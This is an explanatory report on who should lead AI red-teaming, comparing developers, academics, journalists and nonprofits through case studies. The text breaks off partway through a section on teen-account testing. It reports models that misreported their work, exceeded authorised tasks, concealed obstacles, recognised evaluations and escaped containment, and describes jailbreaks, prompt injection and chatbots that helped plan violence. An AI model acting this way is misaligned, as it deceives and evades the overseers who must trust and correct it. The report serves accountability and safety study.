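# Who should lead AI red-teaming: developers, independent organisations or the public

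## What AI red-teaming is and who can lead it

AI red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm, in order to find flaws before they do damage. People, or software tools they direct, act as an attacker or a careless user might, for example by trying to get a chatbot to give dangerous advice or reveal a stranger's address. Companies that build AI models test their own products this way before release. University groups, newsrooms, nonprofit evaluators and hobbyists also do it, the hobbyists for prize money or enjoyment. Anyone who has to commission, permit or judge such a test must therefore decide who should lead it.

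People use the term "red-teaming" loosely. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 described it as organised testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often with the help of the developer, the company that builds and owns the model. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six published exercises and a large body of research and found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it or what should follow from it. They thought that offering it as the answer to every worry about safety came close to "security theater". At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, participants generally agreed that the methods are adversarial, though some practitioners now use the word for safety testing that imitates no adversary. The narrower, adversarial sense is more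 useful and has official backing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes red-team testing as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities and treats it separately from automated, benchmark-type evaluation.

A benchmark gives every model the same questions and scores the answers in the same way, so the scores can be compared. A red-teamer instead reads each answer, changes approach and tries again. In a survey of 23 red-teaming and related tools, CSET found that those built like benchmarks may miss behaviour that only emerges over several turns of conversation, and that they cannot include a new kind of attack until a developer updates them. In practice the two methods overlap, because many tools run prepared attacks in bulk and report the share that succeeded.

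Red-teaming also differs from an audit, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An auditor of a chatbot company might check whether staff really review complaints within the two days that the company promises, while a red-teamer would look for any way to make the system fail. Red-team findings can serve as evidence in an audit, but Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that people who mistake a red-team exercise for an audit may share less about possible weaknesses.

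*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began attacking classified systems to find weaknesses, and by the 1990s companies were hiring "tiger teams" for similar work. AI developers borrowed the term from computer security, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teams still lack the formal rules, realistic models of the attacker and habits of disclosure that the older field built up over decades.

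### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a software company has built a chatbot, including the underlying model, for an online furniture shop. The chatbot answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and can grant small refunds. Before the shop starts using it, somebody proposes a red-team exercise. Whoever leads the exercise decides its questions, testers and methods, when it stops, and what the report will contain. A hundred outsiders could take part by attacking the chatbot without leading the exercise, if the software company made all of those decisions.

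The leader starts by setting out a threat model, which describes the system, the people who might misuse it or be harmed by it, and the harm that could follow. CSET compares this with a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks if it fears burglars and personnel files if it fears con artists, and a team with the wrong tools may leave the bank feeling safer than it is. With the furniture chatbot, the shop will probably worry about customers who talk their way into refunds, while a consumer group might care more about a parent who asks whether a wardrobe needs fixing to the wall and gets a wrong answer. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) points out that a system can look free of discrimination simply because nobody put discrimination on the team's agenda, but also that a very narrow agenda keeps testers from stumbling on risks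 that nobody foresaw.

The organiser next recruits a team. Feffer and colleagues found three kinds in the exercises they studied: experts chosen by the organiser, crowds from online work platforms or live events, and language models used to attack other language models. Who is on the team affects what it finds. Software engineers will look for ways into the order database, while a former call-centre worker knows how angry customers argue. If the shop sells in Poland and every tester writes in English, the exercise will miss failures in Polish.

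Testers also need access to the system. With black-box access they see only its inputs and outputs, as any customer would. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internals and retrain a copy to see what it can be made to do. Grey-box access lies in between. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat information about the model and time to work on it as separate matters. They are right to do so, because having plenty of one does not make up for having too little of another. They note that two outside evaluators, the nonprofit Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the chatbot, the choice might be between the public chat window and a private copy with its safeguards off and its refund log visible. Only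 the developer can provide the private copy, so an outside leader would have to ask for it.

During the attack, the leader controls the hours, the budget and the limits. In computer security, a written agreement called the rules of engagement sets out the scope, what testers must not touch and their legal protection. Here it might forbid any attempt on real customers' accounts. Feffer and colleagues report that crowds under time pressure tended to stay with the kinds of failure that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. A leader who pays per success and stops after one afternoon could end up with fifty variations on the undeserved refund and no findings about leaked addresses.

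Somebody must also grade the results. A chatbot that reads out another customer's address has plainly failed, but it is less clear whether one that grants a £40 refund two days after the deadline has. The leader decides what counts as a failure, whether to set that standard before or after the results come in, and who applies it. More than half of the tools in CSET's survey used an AI model to judge the answers, none had explicit provision for human scoring, and their documentation offered no guarantee that the scores were reliable. Having people regrade a sample would catch some of the errors, but it would add to the cost.

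The organisers of a red-teaming exercise must decide what to report and to whom. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, and the organisers of only three published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. In one of those three, they released the full set of 38,961 attacks. There was no common standard for reporting. The software company might tell the furniture shop everything or send it a one-page summary. It might also warn the other shops that use the same chatbot.

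The last steps of red-teaming are fixing the flaws and retesting. Majumdar and colleagues say that red-teaming becomes a performance without a process for tracking the findings, ranking them, acting on them and checking the repairs. AI models are harder to repair than ordinary software, where a small change to the code often fixes a flaw. Sinha and colleagues stress that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so the practical remedy may lie outside the model. For example, the shop's payment software could refuse any refund that breaks the rules, whatever the chatbot has promised. A fix by one developer also may not reach others. According to Sinha and colleagues, researchers told OpenAI about a flaw that let outsiders extract training data, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. An outside leader can press for a fix and retest the model,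 but the developer has to make the fix.

### Three parties and three kinds of leader

Testers are usually sorted by their relation to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of independence that runs from first-party testing by the developer's own staff, through second-party testing by outsiders under contract to the developer, to third-party testing by outsiders independent of it. If the furniture chatbot is tested, the software company's engineers are first-party testers, a security firm the company hires is a second-party tester, and a consumer magazine that tests the chatbot on its own initiative is a third-party tester.

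The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, uses "third-party assessments" differently, to mean work that its member firms arrange to confirm their own safety claims. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise presents such tests as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Longpre and colleagues would class an outside laboratory under contract to one of these firms as a second party. Readers who see "third-party" in a company's safety report therefore need to know who commissioned the work before they can judge how independent it was.

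The scale also leaves out who made the decisions, and for that it helps to name three kinds of leader. Developers are one. Civic testing organisations are another: university groups, newsrooms, campaign groups and nonprofit evaluators that test AI systems for a public purpose. The last kind is the public, including hobbyist jailbreakers, who look unasked for inputs that make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. (Government institutes test models as well, with powers and duties of their own.)

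Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. A nonprofit evaluator may design every attack on the furniture chatbot under a contract that lets the software company read the report first and remove parts of it. The evaluator's staff have a public mission, but the developer still decides what the report discloses, which is one of the decisions that make up leadership. Or the company may announce a public contest, with prizes for anyone who can extract a refund. Even if thousands of people take part, the developer leads, because it chose the target, wrote the rules and will judge the entries. A contest can also give some of that power to others. Longpre and colleagues describe a public exercise at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference, where an independent panel settled disputes over the flaws that participants reported. Testers can also change roles, as when a hobbyist who embarrassed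 the company joins its staff a few months later and is bound by a confidentiality clause. Because the tester's label is a poor guide to who leads in such cases, it is better to check who had the final say at each stage of the exercise.

### Five points of comparison

Five questions allow a fair comparison between leaders as different as an AI company and a teenager with a laptop.

Independence is the freedom to choose the question, the methods, the stopping point and the content of the report without the developer's consent. A leader has a conflict of interest if it stands to gain or lose from a particular result. An independent leader can still have such a conflict. A newspaper, for example, may be wholly independent of the software company but want a story, which a well-behaved chatbot will not supply. Developers have an inherent conflict. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that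 pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release, and they warn of pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope or sign off early. In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

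Access covers what testers can see and do, what the developer tells them and how long they have. Testers with more access tend to be less independent, because those with the deepest access are usually employees or contractors. Some outside testers work inside a developer to get round this, but that arrangement has its own difficulties.

Accountability means having to answer for one's actions, and it applies to both the testers and the organisation under test. Sinha and colleagues ask testers to act in good faith and stay within the agreed bounds, and ask the organisation to offer legal protection, permit publication after a grace period and collaborate on repairs. An anonymous hobbyist answers to almost nobody, but the same may be true of a company that receives a damaging report and does nothing with it.

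Disclosure covers who is told about the findings, when and in how much detail. According to UK AISI's summary of its argument, Canada's AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to be open about their aims and methods but withhold material that could help an attacker, such as details of successful jailbreaks.

### What it means to find nothing

Suppose the testers spend a week on the furniture chatbot and report no serious flaw. That result alone doesn't show whether the chatbot is sound or the search was weak. CSET points out that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Charnock and colleagues add the main practical reason, that limited access and short deadlines lead to more false negatives, where testers miss dangerous capabilities that are present.

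A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the quality of the search. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the chatbot has a serious flaw, and let *d* be the probability that the search would find the flaw if it were there. Assuming that testers never report a flaw that does not exist, the probability that one remains after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

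If *p* is 0.5, a thorough search that would catch nine flaws in ten, and finds none, lowers the probability of a serious flaw to about 9 per cent. A weak search that would catch only two in ten lowers it to about 44 per cent, yet both results would be reported as "no serious flaws found".

In practice nobody knows *d*. It depends on the threat model, the team, the access, the hours and the grading, so it depends largely on who leads the work. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of AI red-teaming as coverage, a view of the whole "harm surface" of a system, but a team can only cover what it is given the time and means to test. A developer with a launch date can keep *d* low without falsifying anything, by asking a narrow question and stopping early. A newsroom or someone seeking a prize has good reason to keep looking, and some reason to exaggerate minor failures.

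These temptations differ in how much damage they do. If a hobbyist claims that the chatbot gives away addresses, the software company can repeat the attempt, even if it does not trust the hobbyist. A claim to have found nothing cannot be checked this way, so the reader has to judge it by what is known about the search and whether the person who ran it wanted to find anything.

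## Red-teaming led by the model's developer

A developer can attack its model months before outsiders see it, with the safeguards on or off, and can fix what it finds. It also has to sell the model, which can affect how hard it looks for flaws.

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, describes an early large exercise. The company paid 324 crowdworkers to try to draw harmful answers from its models in conversation, and they produced the 38,961 attacks mentioned earlier. The researchers found that larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained on human feedback, but the other kinds tested showed no such trend. Anthropic led the exercise, since it chose the models, wrote the instructions and analysed the results. Developers still pay outsiders to attack their models, but they now also use in-house teams and automated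 attackers, and they start before the model is finished.

### From early checkpoint to release

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a campaign in four steps. OpenAI first decides what to test and recruits suitable people. It then chooses which versions of the model they will use, and gives them instructions, an interface and a format for recording their findings. Finally, it turns the results into repeatable tests. In-house teams generally set the first priorities because they have seen the early results and know which new abilities to expect. Outside experts can then expand or refine the list. OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own when testing GPT-4, while misinformation and bias in pictures mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

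The choice of version matters because a model keeps changing until release, and often afterwards. Developers save copies during training, called checkpoints, and a test of one copy may say little about the next. Ahmad and colleagues compare four stages:

| Version under test | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint without safeguards | The model's basic abilities and some unexpected risks | The full extent of its abilities, because an unfinished model is hard to use, and the effect of any safeguards |
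| Later version with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | The protections that the developer has yet to add |
| Version with safeguards in both the model and the software around it | How many of the protections work together | Enforcement and monitoring that start only at launch |
| Released product | How the whole system behaves in ordinary use | The chance to act before users arrive |

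After the attacks, OpenAI has to decide whether each worrying answer breaks company policy. If no policy covers it, the company must write one or change what it wants the model to do. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice, and OpenAI built safeguards and new tests in response. For DALL-E 3, the company had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the ones testers had written, then checked automatically whether the system refused or rewrote the bad requests. These automated tests are easy to repeat on every new version, but they are much less likely to find kinds of failure that nobody has thought of yet.

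Microsoft has had a dedicated AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations up to October 2024. The team starts from the harm a system could cause and works backwards, considering what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with a short story. The team also found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that many weaknesses lie outside the model. In one video-processing product, an outdated software component could have let an attacker reach internal resources. Red-teamers would have missed this flaw if they had tested only the AI model. The product's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

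Microsoft had too many products to test entirely by hand, so it built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that generates attacks, runs them and scores the answers. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so repeating prompts helps to show how often a failure occurs. When the team looked for gender bias in an image generator, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues use AI to judge simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but turn to specialists for medicine and cybersecurity. They also have testers play ordinary users, including people in distress, because a chatbot can do harm even when nobody is attacking it. In a test of the Phi-3.5 models, safe behaviour carried over surprisingly well from English to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but the team does not assume that this would hold for languages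 with less training data.

By autumn 2026 developers were testing for a wider range of failures. They report the results in system cards, which accompany a model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, covers jailbreaks in single exchanges and over several turns, as well as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It also covers users under 18, mental health, and whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving its users. The questions about restrictions and deception matter more now that models carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. A red-team result for one form may not hold for the other, so readers need to know which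 form was tested.

Testing also now starts before the public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes protections at three stages. The company isolates models during research, tests and monitors their behaviour when its own staff start to use them, and guards against misuse when the public gets access.

Some cards include work by outsiders. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the July 2026 card for Anthropic's model of that name, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes UK AISI's verdict that the model performed broadly like Claude Mythos 5 but modestly worse. OpenAI went further in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and the nonprofit evaluator METR, that will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards on site.

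### What the developer does best

The main advantage is that developers can find a flaw early, when it may be easy to fix and has not harmed anyone outside the company. Testers of DALL-E 2 found a class of requests that got past its defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before it deployed the system. Early tests can also change how a company handles a model. According to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, OpenAI said on 1 September 2026 that internal testing had shown its unreleased Astra model to be significantly more capable than its best public model, and that Astra needed extra layers of protection during development as well as at release.

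The developer can also repeat the cycle of testing and repair. Microsoft's red team looks for flaws, leaves the repairs to the product teams, then attacks again. Bullwinkel and colleagues call these rounds break-fix cycles and used them on the Phi-3 models. Repetition is important because repairs, and changes made for other reasons, can introduce new weaknesses. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his review of the November 2026 card for OpenAI's next models, Mowshowitz quotes the company's admission that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, after which it adjusted what the models would refuse. An outsider could have made the same comparison only once the new models were available.

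Knowledge of the system is harder to assess as an advantage for developers, because it can help outsiders just as much when the developer shares it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's team learned how the product was built and later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another kind of attack, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time.

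OpenAI presents this as a success for cooperation, and it was. But two serious flaws had survived the company's own testing and reached the public, and finding them took a fresh team as well as inside knowledge.

All this is expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to run external red-teaming of this kind at scale. The maker of the furniture chatbot would have the same legal right as OpenAI to inspect and repair its own model, but might have only two engineers and a week to do it.

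### Incentives that can bend the findings

Several pressures can lead a developer to search less thoroughly, or to report less than it finds.

Launch dates are the most obvious pressure. Discovering a serious flaw a week before release costs more than discovering it three months before, because the company has already announced the product and promised it to customers. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its rival Anthropic was days from its stock-market debut, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The timing suggests how expensive another month's delay might have been, though it does not prove that anyone rushed the tests.

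A written finding can also become evidence in court. If the furniture chatbot reads out a customer's address and she sues, her lawyer will ask what the software company knew before launch. A report describing the leak could look worse than no report if the company never fixed it. Managers might therefore prefer to discuss findings without writing them down, or to run tests that don't check for address leaks. It is hard to establish how often this happens at AI developers, since a company that avoids writing things down leaves few records. Ahmad and colleagues do mention legal considerations and intellectual property as possible reasons to keep a test in house. But a company that never looked for an obvious flaw may also have to explain why it didn't.

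Choices about scope are better documented in public. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, April 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI may have had good reasons, and it could still test for those harms under other policies. But a harm not rated critical is less likely to delay a release, so testers have less reason to spend their limited time on it. The company also decides what counts as a failure. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside red-teamers and the organisation deploying the system may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable. The organisation's view normally prevails in these disagreements.

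Hiring outsiders is the usual answer to these worries, and Ahmad and colleagues say that it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. It helps, but a contractor who hopes for more work has a reason to go easy on the client. A confidentiality clause may also prevent the contractor from correcting a flattering summary. Red-teamers also stand to lose early access, which Ahmad and colleagues note can give them an unfair lead in their own research or business, because the developer can decide not to invite them back.

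Gray Swan, a red-teaming company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December. It said that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control over them, unlike its private evaluations for AI laboratories (Gray Swan, 2026). The firm may be equally rigorous in both, but readers who see its name in a developer's report should find out whether it could have published a result that the developer disliked.

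### The shortened tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for the newer o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester as saying that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

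As well as complaints about speed, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays two about method. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by retraining a copy of the model to see what it could be made to do. According to the Financial Times, it had run these tests only on older and less capable models. The company had also tested checkpoints that it then developed further, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

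OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed out that no common standard requires the retraining tests, and said it followed best practice and documented what it did.

The account is good evidence that people had less time to test. Several of those involved said so, and OpenAI defended the pace of the work in its reply. The account is much weaker evidence that the company missed something dangerous in o3, and no published summary identifies such a failure. The number of days is also a poor measure of effort, since automated attackers can try more in an afternoon than a small team can in a month, though mostly variations on what people already know. The main disagreement is about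 *d*, the chance of catching a serious flaw. The testers thought it had fallen, while OpenAI thought automation had made up for the lost time. OpenAI could settle the matter by planting known flaws in a model and publishing the share that the old and new procedures each caught.

The company's answer on checkpoints seems inconsistent with its own research. Five months earlier, Ahmad and colleagues had warned that versions without some or all safeguards will not represent the safety of the model the developer intends to release. A late checkpoint may well be close enough to the final model. OpenAI could show this by repeating a sample of the tests on the final model and reporting any differences, which would take far less time than a second full campaign.

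Outside evaluators also had little time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI. Short deadlines seem to result from competition between developers, so replacing one company's managers would probably not end them.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company that spends less time looking for flaws may still act on the ones it finds. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that, after internal tests, it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

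The decision to pause the release involved a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to what Jain called laziness, the tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult. But a model that persists may also carry on when it should stop and ask. OpenAI could have advertised the persistence and played down this risk.

The case counts against the claim that commercial pressure always wins, because the company stopped a launch planned for the following month on the basis of its own tests. An outside organisation could have published a warning, but it could not have withdrawn the product. It is less certain that red-teaming in the strict sense led to the decision, because the press reported internal tests and safety evaluations without saying how many were adversarial.

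Other details limit what one can conclude. Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the Wall Street Journal did not say which ones. The decision also came after two OpenAI models had escaped containment that summer and breached the developer platform Hugging Face, and just after the company's chief executive had backed calls for slower development. Releasing a model with known control problems would have been embarrassing at any time, but especially then.

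Paying customers would also notice faults of this kind. A business does not want software that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work, so OpenAI's commercial interests roughly matched the interests of safety in this case. The Astra case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a harder test, such as a flaw that left customers happy and put only other people at risk.

OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model does what people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That is uncomfortably close to one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The new model may still have been far better than GPT-6.1, but a reader would need the standard and both models' scores to know whether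 it passed the same standard.

According to the same card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety, whoever ran the test. A developer has the best chance of noticing this, because it can study the model's internal workings and its behaviour in daily use. It also has the most to lose by disclosing that its own tests have become less reliable, so OpenAI deserves some credit for doing so.

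### What outside ratings find

Developers could bind themselves in advance through their safety frameworks, the policies in which they explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies for the organisation SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

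The companies scored especially poorly on independent checks. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues concluded that independent oversight mechanisms were "largely absent". These scores suggest that few companies had promised in writing to let anyone outside the chain of command check the safety team's conclusions. A company that scored zero on internal audit may still use outside testers, since internal auditors are employees.

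The frameworks also let the companies decide much of their own scope. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which is what open-ended red-teaming is for. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so one company lowering its standards could allow the others to do the same.

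The law may encourage some of this vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that a California statute, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to promise "appropriate" testing rather than, say, a six-week outside test, because a breach of the vaguer promise is much harder to prove. Legislators could reduce this incentive by setting minimum terms for everyone.

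These ratings are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. OpenAI's on-site assessments, for example, began after the ratings came out. But inexperience cannot explain all of the low scores, because the raters calculated that a company that copied its peers' best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

Ahmad and colleagues, writing about OpenAI's own programme, said that red-teaming needs thresholds set from outside and a way to hold companies accountable for the risks it uncovers. All twelve companies in the ratings scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

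## Red-teaming led by academics, journalists and nonprofit evaluators

Outsiders can ask questions that a developer would rather avoid, and they can publish the answers. Their questions depend a good deal on their profession. In the case of the furniture chatbot, an academic might compare twenty shops' chatbots to see whether customers who write in Polish get fewer refunds than those who write in English. A journalist might pose as the parent with the unsteady wardrobe and publish the reply. A nonprofit evaluator might ask the software company for a private copy of the chatbot with its safeguards off, then spend a week trying to extract other customers' addresses.

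### Academics

Academics usually look for an open question, preferably one whose answer will apply to more than one product. They choose a method, run it on several systems and describe it in enough detail for others to repeat. Before a journal or conference publishes the paper, peer reviewers check its reasoning and statistics. They rarely rerun the tests, so they catch bad arguments more reliably than bad data.

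The best-known example, *Gender Shades* (2018), is older than today's chatbots. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Existing sets of test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people, so the researchers built their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and labelled each by sex and skin tone. Each product was wrong about at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men but more than 20 per cent of the darker-skinned women. The companies' overall error rates, which ranged from about 6 to 12 per cent, hid this gap.

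Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then asked whether naming the companies had made any difference. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), they repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
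| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

These figures fit the idea that public embarrassment leads companies to fix flaws, but they don't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and both may have been improving too. The named companies may also have had better engineers, or may have tuned their software to do well on this kind of photograph. Still, all three cut their errors by 17 points or more in little over a year, and the publicity very likely contributed. The two studies were closer to benchmarks than to red-teaming, but red-teamers can also test rival products side by side and publish the companies' names.

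The main distortion in academic work is publication bias. A team that tests twenty chatbots and finds nothing unusual may struggle to get its results published, so the published record probably makes failures look more common than they are. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering their studies, which means filing their questions and methods before they see any results, and by releasing their data when that would not help an attacker.

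Academic publication is also slow. Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in the spring of 2017 and published in February 2018. A chatbot company may replace its model in that time, and readers then can't be sure the finding still applies.

### Journalists and campaign groups

Journalists tend to start with a kind of user their readers will recognise. They open an ordinary account, behave as that user might and see how the system responds, then ask the company to comment before they publish. Campaign groups use much the same methods, and often share their results with a newsroom in advance or run the test with one.

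*Fake Friend* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation. Its researchers opened accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds: one with suicidal thoughts, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each child and held conversations of up to two hours. They then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the programming interface (API) for software developers. They judged 638 of the 1,200 answers, or 53 per cent, to be harmful. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped to settle disagreements.

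All 638 harmful answers obtained through the API came from 36 of the 60 prompts. Those 36 produced harmful answers 89 per cent of the time on average, while the other 24 produced none in 20 attempts each. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose. Their list mixed requests for plainly dangerous instructions with questions that a health leaflet might answer, and another reasonable list could have produced a figure of 30 or 80 per cent. The test shows that ChatGPT would repeatedly give dangerous answers to a child's account, but not how likely that is to happen in an ordinary conversation.

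The same prompts led to harmful answers more often in the app, in 45 of 60 cases. CCDH suggested that hidden instructions in the app might have made the model more compliant. Another possible reason is that the researchers could persist after a refusal in the app, as a determined teenager might, whereas the bulk test sent only the prepared prompts.

Two Associated Press reporters checked some of this before publication. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, say they reviewed more than three hours of the recorded conversations. They left out details that could harm readers, and they reported that the chatbot typically gave warnings first and often offered a crisis hotline. OpenAI told them it was still working on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations, but did not directly address the findings.

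CCDH's own presentation was less balanced. Its chief executive told the reporters that the guardrails were "barely there", although his researchers had judged 47 per cent of the answers harmless. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), a summary for the public, stressed how few minutes it had taken to get dangerous advice. CCDH also claimed in the full report that the failures were deliberately designed features, which nobody can establish by reading a chatbot's answers. CCDH campaigns for change and asks readers for donations to fund that work, so it has good reason to present its findings as starkly as it can.

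In a later test comparing companies' chatbots, CCDH and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude actively discouraged the user in 76 per cent of its responses. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. That is a fair reason to ignore small differences between the chatbots, but the gap between helping every time and usually refusing is too wide to dismiss. It also makes it harder for the other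 companies to argue that refusal is technically impossible.

### A stronger test of teenagers' accounts

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised better protection for users under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 7 October, rated it an "Unacceptable Risk". The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a group that studies and campaigns on children's use of technology. Its researchers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch from accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. Daily Sabah's *ChatGPT for Teens deemed ‘unacceptable risk’ to children* reports that child psychiatrists and a paediatrician were among the experts who reviewed the responses.

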